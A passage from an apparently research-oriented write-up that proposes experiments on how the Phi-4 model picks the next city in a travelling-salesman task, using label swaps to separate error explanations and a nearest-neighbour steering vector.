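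Researchers should write down their predictions about errors before they look at the test results. At city 5 on the printed map, with only city 0 visited besides the current one, city 4 is nearest at 26, followed by city 1 at 29, city 3 at 31 and city 2 at 42. If Phi-4 compares distances imprecisely, its most common mistake should be choosing city 1. A preference for low city numbers would produce the same mistake, but swapping the labels of cities 1 and 2 would distinguish the two explanations. The most common mistake would then be city 2 if the cause is imprecise comparison, and still city 1 if it is a preference for low numbers.

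As described so far, the experiment would test whether Phi-4 can follow an instruction. To connect it to AlgoTrace, researchers would ask Phi-4 for a short tour without naming a strategy, and repeat the swaps with and without the nearest-neighbour vector. Lippl and colleagues have released their code, which should make the vector easier to reproduce. Researchers should use a separate set of maps to choose the vector's layer and strength.

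If the vector selects the procedure identified in the earlier swap experiments, the swaps should more often change Phi-4's next city as nearest neighbour predicts when the vector is present. The vector should leave the coordinates for the current city mostly unchanged, since selecting a strategy doesn't change which city the model is at. If the vector produced more nearest-neighbour tours but the swaps had no more effect than without it, Phi-4 would probably be producing those tours in some other way.
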